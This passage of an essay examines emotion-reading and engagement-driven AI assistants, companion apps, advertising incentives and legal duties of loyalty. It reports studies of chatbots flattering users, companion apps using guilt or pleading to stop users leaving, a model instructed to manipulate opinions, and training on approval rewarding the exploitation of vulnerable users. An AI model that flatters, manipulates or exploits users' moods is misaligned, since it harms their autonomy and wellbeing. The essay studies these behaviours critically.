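| Trust in the model's moral character | +6% | +9% |
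| Willingness to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

People trusted the flattering model more, although it left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also described it as fair or objective about as often as other people described the critical model that way. Users' belief that an assistant is impartial is therefore weak evidence that it is.

The live experiment had no neutral model. It compared a flattering model with one that told participants they were wrong. Part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise and leading them to rate the harsh model poorly. The quarrels were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions just after the chat, not whether they later apologised.

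Models available in 2025 often sided with the user without being told to. Researchers gave 11 of them 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

### Approval in real conversations

People's ratings of real conversations raise a similar concern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined conversations with the company's chatbot Claude. The researchers call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act against her values. A transcript rarely shows whether this happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. A chatbot might create that potential by confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against her, or by writing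 every message she sends to her boyfriend.

Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. They rated 0.076 per cent, or about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and potential for distortion was more common the more vulnerable the user appeared.

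To learn what users thought, the researchers turned to a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole set:

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
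| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. People who had sent a message that Claude wrote for them sometimes regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues identified distorted actions and value judgements partly from such expressions of regret, so the low ratings for those cases are hardly surprising. The result for beliefs is more worrying, because developers can't use ratings to detect harm that users haven't noticed.

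The ratings don't prove that people liked these conversations because they were disempowering. People who come for agreement and get it may be easier to please than other users. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate a chatbot may also differ from those who don't.

Instead of training on raw ratings, many developers use a preference model, which scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The answers it chose were disempowering about as often as the full set of answers. The preference model did not favour disempowering answers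 as users' ratings had, but it did not reliably select against them either.

### Keeping users from leaving

Companies that run companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertisements, so they have a reason to keep people talking. A goodbye signals exactly when a user is about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used GPT-4o to play the users of six apps. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers judged the companion's last reply.

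In the five commercial apps, 37.4 per cent of replies to farewells (374 of 1,000) were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. Most often, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Some companions claimed they would suffer, and others described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies to 200 farewells. Including Flourish lowers the overall rate to 31 per cent.

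Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium features at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to delay them, but one app is not enough to establish that the business model is the reason. The audit also does not show why the other apps behaved as they did. Their makers may have trained them on engagement or instructed them to delay departures, or the underlying models may have imitated possessive characters from fiction.

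De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, picked a goodbye message and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Says a friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
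| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids her to go | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complains that she got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Says that she exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did, up to about six times as long. The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, is closest to the increase in messages.

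Participants also rated how they had felt on reading the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when Jessie had one more thing to say. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages, but not why they stayed longer, which fits someone who sends an annoyed answer and leaves. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to go, and many participants were being polite. A log would record all of this as engagement, although it was no sign that people were benefiting. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this gap between engagement and benefit in theory.

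In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. In the third, 1,137 people only read a reply and judged the company behind it. The pleading and arm-grabbing replies made them more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply did not have these effects, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Because the most effective tactic did no measurable harm to the company's reputation, customer anger may not push companies to drop it.

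The participants were paid and had not talked to Jessie before. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might find its pleading harder to resist, or might have learned to ignore it.

### When manipulative wording does not work

Manipulative wording has less predictable effects when the aim is to change someone's opinion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of food supplements. About a third then read one-sided information cards, while the others talked with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to favour one side. For half of those conversing with it, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards,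 participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of their payment to support a campaign.

An AI judge checked the conversations about policy for eight manipulative tactics. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it did not. But people who talked to the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed their views on policy, became more certain of them or acted on them.

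The results varied by subject. With investments, the manipulative instructions made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held, but no more likely to switch sides or invest. With supplements, the instructions made people more likely to switch sides. Without the instructions, the model was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. A company therefore can't assume that a result on one subject holds for others.

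Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had disparaged other people or groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

The results are compatible with the strong effect of Jessie's replies, because getting someone to chat for another minute is easier than persuading them to adopt a new opinion. The studies also used invented funds and supplements, partly because the researchers could not ethically cause real harm. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, an article for Google DeepMind, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

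### How much knowing the individual adds

Jessie's goodbye was the same sentence for everyone in a group. A system that monitors its users could choose the sentence most likely to work on each of them, and some research on psychological targeting suggests that this would be more effective. Akbulut and colleagues cite Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that messages from generative AI were significantly more persuasive when it had tailored them to the reader's psychological profile.

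Experiments with conversational AI have found less benefit from personalisation. According to the same review, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation had only a small effect on a model's persuasiveness, while the amount of factual information in its answers mattered more. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The earlier simulation of political messages matched to personality also rested on small effects.

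Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree partly because they define and carry out personalisation differently. Conversation may also make a stored profile less useful. If a man says he opposes a policy because of his mother's pension, a chatbot can talk about pensions without knowing anything about him beforehand. An advertisement can't adapt to a reply, so what the advertiser knows in advance matters more.

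A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose tailoring a message raises its success rate from 10 to 60 per cent among the 2 per cent of people whose weakness it exploits, and changes nothing for anyone else. The overall rate rises only from 10 to 11 per cent. A study might report that tailoring had a negligible benefit, even though it changed the decisions of half the vulnerable group.

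Personal data can also make a model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited such undue agreement, each written to fit a fictional person. When a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message, undue agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to the match between the person and the message. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

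This experiment measured flattery, which may leave a user's opinion unchanged or harden it. But people in the quarrel experiments trusted a flattering model more, so flattery could make later persuasion easier. A user might then follow the model's advice about a loan or a treatment. None of these experiments followed real people through the whole sequence, from a personal profile to flattery, trust and a decision.

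### Text without cameras or sensors

None of the chatbot studies described here reports using a camera, voice analysis or a bodily sensor to read people's emotions. The model that Williams and colleagues trained picked out vulnerable users from written backgrounds. Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to look for distress in transcripts of past conversations, and De Freitas and colleagues asked about anger and curiosity in a questionnaire. King says Google DeepMind will next study how audio, video and image inputs affect manipulation.

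The studies show that, without biometric sensors, a chatbot can flatter people, delay them when they try to leave and, at least in simulation, single out those who are vulnerable. A rule limited to biometric data, like the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, would not prevent these behaviors.

Whether sensors would make exploitation worse depends partly on their accuracy. In the example with 100 users, honest advice for everyone earned 98 approvals. Suppose that the model instead relies on a detector that catches 90 per cent of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, and that it encourages everyone the detector flags:

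approvals = 0.95 × 98 + 0.90 × 2 = 94.9

The model loses more approvals from wrongly flagged users than it gains from vulnerable ones, so training would favour honesty. If a better detector wrongly flags only 1 per cent, the result changes:

approvals = 0.99 × 98 + 0.90 × 2 ≈ 98.8

Targeting now gets more approval than honesty. Training with more accurate emotion recognition could therefore teach a model to exploit people when training with a crude detector would not. The example assumes that every approval counts equally and that the model has no better clues than the detector provides. In the simulation, the written backgrounds were clear enough for targeting without a sensor.

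A sensor could also supply the training reward. Users can ignore a thumbs-up button, but a camera could check for a smile after every sentence. A chatbot trained on smiles would learn to make users smile, but the study of airline passengers with lost luggage found that smiles are weak evidence of good humour. The woman writing at one in the morning might smile at a joke that kept her from going to bed, and the system would record her smile as approval.

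## What it would take to trust such a system

A user cannot inspect what a chatbot has learned from her smiles. She can stop using it, check its behaviour as best she can, or trust it. Philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance, and the difference affects what she can reasonably expect from a machine and from the company that runs it.

### Trust and reliance

People can't guard everything they care about. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), notes that she can't always watch her stamp collection or travel with her rubber tree, so she sometimes has to leave them with other people. Those people then have some freedom in how they look after her things, which they could use to harm her. If they fail, they can betray her or at least let her down if she trusted them, but only disappoint her if she merely relied on them. Kant's neighbours, who supposedly set their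 clocks by his daily walk, merely relied on him and would have had no right to feel betrayed if he had overslept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust gives the simpler example of an alarm clock, which can break without betraying its owner.

A driver only needs to rely on her car's distraction warning, not trust it, because the device has almost no freedom in what it does. A general AI assistant chooses what to say, when to end a conversation and perhaps what to buy. People normally give that much discretion only to someone they trust.

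The political scientist Russell Hardin proposed a test for when trust is sensible. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes it from his *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002): I trust you because "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". You want our relationship to continue, so you have your own reason to take my interests seriously. A village baker, for example, has a reason not to sell mouldy bread, because customers would soon stop coming.

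This works for the baker because customers notice mould and can shop elsewhere. A casino also wants to keep a gambler coming back, but it earns more when he ignores his own interests. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of engagement, a platform could keep making its content harder to leave until users gained almost nothing from it, and still not lose them. A company's wish to keep a user is therefore a good reason to trust it only if the user would notice bad treatment and leave.

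It is also unclear whether either account applies to software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trusting institutions or robots only if such trust shares important features with trust between people. A chatbot can produce the words "I care about you", but it loses no income if the user leaves, and other people chose its training goal. Unless it has something like goodwill, it can fail the user without betraying them. The company that runs it fits both accounts better, since it has its own interests and can make and break promises. But its owners can sell it, its managers can leave and its money can run out, so a user who trusts it today may be dealing with different people next year.

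The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Baier's view, people who monitor and constrain someone may rely on that person but do not trust them. So a user who checked every reply for signs of manipulation would not be trusting her assistant. But someone else can do the checking. An airline passenger can relax partly because inspectors have examined the plane, and similar inspections could give a chatbot's user good reason to be less vigilant.

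### Three requirements

Even an alarm clock has to keep time, and a system that acts on its user's moods has to be competent too. Hardin's account adds that whoever controls the system must gain from serving her. Since she can observe neither its accuracy nor its maker's motives very well, somebody must also be able to discover failures. Trust in such a system is therefore reasonable only if it meets three requirements:

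1. Reading: it reads the person well enough for the task.
2. Purpose: its maker has built it to serve her.
3. Correction: someone can find out when it fails her and put it right.

To be trusted, such a system would have to read users accurately and be designed to serve their interests. An accurate system with a sales goal would use signs of loneliness to sell people more blankets. One designed to help, but which misreads a nurse's terse messages as tiredness, would keep telling her to go to bed during her shift. The system would also need a way for errors to be reported and corrected, because an update could make it less accurate or change its goal, and otherwise nobody might notice.

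The user's own confidence can't replace any of these. In the experiments on quarrels, people trusted the flattering model more than the critical one. When OpenAI expanded its advertising trial in March 2026, its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". That is evidence that users still trusted ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether they were right to.

### Who pays, and for what

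ChatGPT shows how quickly a maker's incentives can change. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). In February 2026 the company began testing advertisements in the United States, a change the centre links to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of that year. By the end of August the advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, over 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT Ads, which was available in 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

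OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants across several messages, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence the answers and that advertisers never see conversations. It also lets users dismiss an ad, see why it was shown and turn off personalisation. Its help pages state that ads cannot appear near sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health or politics (OpenAI).

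These promises deal with the most obvious dangers, such as a chatbot that recommends a medicine because its manufacturer paid. They don't remove the incentive to keep people talking. Suppose a company shows one advertisement for every five replies and earns two cents per advertisement. A conversation of 10 replies earns it 4 cents and one of 40 earns it 16, even if every answer is honest. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, which should rule out padding them to sell more advertisements, but users have no way to check.

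A ban on sensitive topics also doesn't prevent a system from using people's moods. If a woman writes about her landlord at one in the morning, in ever shorter sentences, her topic is housing, but a system could still infer that she is exhausted and use that to decide when to act. OpenAI has not said that ChatGPT does this, but its announcement does not rule it out.

Subscriptions bring the company's interest closer to the user's. If a user pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent, 500 replies leave it $15 and 1,500 leave it $5, so it gains nothing from dragging out a conversation. But it loses the whole $20 if she cancels, which gives it as much reason to make her dependent as to be useful. Companion apps have subscribers too, and several sent pleading messages to users who tried to say goodbye.

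Subscriptions also leave out people who can't afford them. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans have no advertisements, while people on the free plan can avoid them by accepting fewer messages a day. A lonely man with little money may have to choose between advertisements and less conversation.

When an employer buys the system, the person it monitors is not the customer. The employer's interests and the worker's can still coincide. A hospital that struggles to recruit nurses has a reason to notice exhaustion and lighten the rota. A warehouse with 50 applicants for every vacancy has less reason to do so, and could use the same readings to decide whose contract to end. The software might be identical in both places, so an inspector would have to check how each employer uses it.

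Agents that spend a user's money raise the same conflict of interest as financial advisers who earn commission. Suppose a woman asks her agent for a kettle. A €40 kettle would suit her and pays the agent's maker 2 per cent, or €0.80. A €55 kettle is no better for her and pays 8 per cent, or €4.40. A maker that trained its agent to increase revenue would teach it to recommend the more expensive one. Kopp describes an industry that works to get brands recommended by AI systems, so an agent could favour a product even if the agent's maker took no commission.

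OpenAI has also begun testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an advertisement talk to an agent that a business pays for (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). This is no worse in principle than talking to a shop assistant, provided users know whom the agent works for. The risk is that they will trust the agent because they trust ChatGPT. Kopp warns that people are unlikely to recognise an advertisement inside a conversation they trust, though OpenAI labels its advertisements as sponsored.

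### Meta's patent application

Meta, a large advertising company, has applied for a patent on sensing emotion from speech. In the version The Hacker News (2026) describes, glasses, a watch or a home speaker would record a user's speech, and a model would label each stretch with an emotion and link it to the time, the place and what she was doing. The system could also use her pupil size, her blinking and the posts she likes. One sample summary reads "you're happiest when with friends". According to The Next Web (2026), the system could also relate her moods to when she takes medication.

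The patent application's title mentions fitness coaching, but its three independent claims, which define the invention most broadly, cover emotional analysis without any coaching. This suggests that Meta sees uses for it beyond fitness. Companies often patent ideas they never build, so the application is not evidence of a product or of a plan to sell advertising based on people's moods. Meta has not announced a product, according to The Hacker News.

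A buyer of such a device would still need to know how Meta meant to profit from it. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* points out that Meta makes billions of dollars by targeting advertisements. A daily log of someone's moods would be valuable for that. If Meta sold the device for a high price and promised never to use the log for advertising, the buyer would have some reassurance, and she would have more if the promise were legally binding.

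### Duties of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to make such promises binding in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, must by law act in another person's interest. Balkin argued that some digital companies resemble fiduciaries. They invite users' trust, and users depend on them and reveal a great deal to them, but know little about how they work and can't supervise them. He concluded that the law should require these companies to keep users' information confidential, take care not to harm users with it, and be loyal to them.

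Balkin wanted to hold these companies to fewer duties than the law places on a doctor. They could go on selling advertisements, but they could not win people's trust and then use it against them. He and Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard, gave the example of a map service that sends a driver past a restaurant because the restaurant has paid for it, but tells her this is the best route. By the same standard, an assistant could show the woman at one in the morning a labelled advertisement, but could not use what she had confided about her loneliness to wear down her resistance to it.

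Lina Khan and David Pozen, both then at Columbia Law School, replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main objection runs roughly as follows:

1. The directors of a company must already be loyal to its shareholders, at least under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home.
2. A company that lives on targeted advertising earns more when it learns more about its users and keeps them longer.
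3. So what is best for its shareholders is often bad for its users.
4. Its directors cannot be fully loyal to both.

Khan and Pozen imagine a doctor who earns most of his living by helping other businesses sell things to his patients. Few people would call him loyal just because he kept their records confidential. Khan and Pozen conclude that a duty to users would either give way to the business model or forbid it, and Balkin, who proposed the duty, did not propose a ban. They also fear that a mild duty would make the companies look respectable and distract legislators from stronger measures, such as breaking up the companies.

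Balkin answered that directors' duty to shareholders has never allowed them to break the law. A chemical company's directors may not poison a river even if it is profitable, and a statute could limit the exploitation of users in the same way. Legislators can also state which duty takes priority. A New York privacy bill of 2019 would have placed the duty to consumers above any duty to shareholders, but it did not pass. Balkin also saw no reason why a country could not combine loyalty duties with stronger measures such as strict competition law.

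His reply removes the legal contradiction in the fourth step, but not the incentive in the second. Directors who are forbidden to exploit users will still profit from coming as close to exploitation as the courts allow. Doctors in private practice face a similar temptation to overtreat, and the law copes partly because a court can ask other doctors what a competent one would have done. Companion-makers have no comparable profession whose standards a judge could consult, so a general duty of loyalty would leave a lot undecided until courts had heard many cases.

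In 2021, the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog suggested that legislators combine a general duty of loyalty with specific rules for the situations in which betrayal is most likely. For emotion monitoring, one such rule could be that a company may not use an estimate of a person's mood to sell them anything. An inspector could check for violations of that rule without first deciding what loyalty means.

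### Design measures and the failures they address

Processing readings on the device protects people from leaks, curious employers and later reuse. Amazon took this approach in 2020 with Tone, a feature of its Halo wearable that judged how its wearer sounded. According to The Hacker News, it analysed the voice samples on the wearer's phone and deleted them. A US senator still criticised Halo as unusually intrusive, and Amazon discontinued it in 2023 without giving privacy as the reason. Meta's application includes versions that work on the device and others that keep a log on servers. But readings that never leave a phone can still be used against its owner. The phone could infer that she is lonely, pick an advertisement for a blanket from a list it had already downloaded, and show it to her.

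To prevent that, a company has to keep emotional data away from the systems that choose products, prices and posts. This is the most direct way to meet the purpose requirement, but a sales system can still learn to exploit a mood that nobody has labelled. An auditor could test for this with pairs of invented accounts that make the same requests, one in cheerful messages at noon and the other in weary messages at night. If the weary accounts regularly got more advertisements or higher prices, the company would have to explain why, even if its software didn't classify users by mood.

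To correct misreadings, users also need to be able to see and edit what the system has inferred about them. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (Wu, 2026) describes a system that makes this easier by writing its profile of a user as a paragraph of ordinary English. The system infers a person's goals and habits from her past messages, predicts what she will do next, and revises the profile when the prediction is wrong. A user could read that paragraph and delete a false sentence. Similarly, in Meta's application, each emotional label would come with a citation of the words that prompted it, so a user labeled angry could see that the label was based on a film she had quoted.

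Wu's results also give reason not to rely on such profiles. The system was right about the decisions of 100 Reddit users 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Without any profile it was right 58 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3 points among 100 people could easily be luck. A profile can sound as if it was written by someone who knows the user well and still add very little accuracy. Correcting a readable profile also doesn't help if the company keeps a second, unreadable one for its advertisements.

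A user can only correct a system if she knows it is monitoring her. The Hacker News reported that, from August 2026, EU law would require systems that infer emotions from biometric signals to disclose that they do so. This requirement covers systems that use a camera or voice sensor more clearly than a chatbot that infers sadness from text.

Asking before acting addresses errors about what the person wants and what is good for her. The assistant can offer to help her wind down instead of dimming the lights and ending the conversation. Since constant questions are tiring, it also needs a rule for when to say nothing. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose one for systems that suggest places to visit. Such a system would make a suggestion only if its expected regret is small:

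E[value of her best option − value of the suggestion] ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest expected loss that the designer will accept. Suppose a famous restaurant across town is worth 8 units to the user, but getting there subtracts 5, so she gains 3. A café on her street is worth 5, and getting there subtracts 1, so she gains 4. The restaurant would leave her better off than staying at home, but she would lose 1 unit by choosing it over the café. If ε is 0.5, that loss is too large, so the system must suggest the café or make no suggestion.

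Uğurel and Yabe tested their rule on simulated travellers because nobody can observe how a real person's evening would have gone without the suggestion. In practice, the system would have to estimate all these values from a user's behaviour, which is difficult. Still, the rule allows the system to make no suggestion, whereas a system that maximises clicks always recommends something.

None of these measures shows whether people are better off with the system, so outsiders would have to run trials to find out. They could randomly assign volunteers to different versions of an assistant and ask them a few days later whether they regretted the time or money they had spent. They should also record sleep and contact with friends, because people who have withdrawn from others may not regret it. OpenAI is already expanding the tools that help businesses measure the effect of their advertisements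 (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026)), and a trial of this kind would measure how those advertisements affect the people who see them.

Such trials would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in regret from 20 to 25 per cent, researchers need about 1,100 people in each group. If the system harms only a vulnerable 2 per cent, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, each group would need about 55,000 people to include 1,100 vulnerable ones. Recruiting only vulnerable people would allow a smaller trial, but researchers would have to protect participants from the harm being measured.

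Another obstacle is that some effects take a long time to appear. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, drew on a workshop of 13 researchers, regulators and people from civil society and business. They argue that surveys and ordinary randomised trials often miss how a relationship with an AI system develops, since both the user and the system keep changing. They recommend combining trials with long-term studies of users, and basing regulation on the effects researchers observe. Most of the participants worked on AI safety or were critics of AI, and few built AI products, which may be why they seldom disagreed. But their point about time is hard to dispute, because a two-week trial can't detect a dependence that takes a year to develop, and by the end of that year the company may have replaced the model.

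### Four systems compared

The requirements give different results for different products:

| System | Reading | Purpose | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitor | Good enough for long glances away from the road | Serves the driver and other road users | Easy: drivers notice false alarms and testers can repeat the test |
| Companion app | Too weak to tell dependence from comfort | Doubtful if the maker earns more from attachment | Hard: harm is slow and the user may welcome it |
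| General assistant | Often good enough to ask a question, seldom to act without one | Varies with the task and the source of income | Partial: users can correct replies but can't inspect training or advertising |
| Workplace tool | Better for events, such as a scream, than for moods | Serves the employer first | Depends on whether employees can complain safely |

The driver monitor can be trusted because of the limits on what it does, and it could become untrustworthy if those limits changed. A car maker could use the same camera, just as accurately, to see which roadside advertisements a driver looks at. EU law forbids passing on readings from the compulsory system, but a driver may not know whether her car has a second system with different rules.

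Companion apps do worst, although they invite trust more openly than the other systems. Users confide in them as they would in a friend, and may feel betrayed when an update changes a companion's personality. A better business model would help. The wellness app Flourish, which sold no premium features when researchers tested it, did not pressure users to stay when they said goodbye. A maker could also charge for a course of fixed length, as some therapists do, and publish an independent trial of how users were doing six months later. Without such evidence, a user may reasonably rely on a companion for an hour's entertainment, but has little reason to trust its advice to stay.

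Whether to trust a general assistant depends on the task. The woman at one in the morning can sensibly rely on it to tell her how long the drive will take, because she can check. She can accept its suggestion that she sounds tired, because she knows whether she is. She has less reason to let it choose a blanket for her, and the least reason if the shop receives its estimate of her loneliness from the conversation. A maker could earn more trust by keeping conversation and shopping separate and letting auditors confirm the separation. An assistant that can make payments could also hold any purchase she makes after midnight until she confirms it at breakfast, provided she chose that rule herself.

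Employees could trust a workplace tool if they controlled it. If a hospital offered staff a wristband that measures stress and reports only to the wearer, a trade union could choose the auditor, have the wristbands tested after each update and publish the findings. The union would also need the power to have the wristbands switched off, because an employer that could ignore the findings would have little reason to fix problems.
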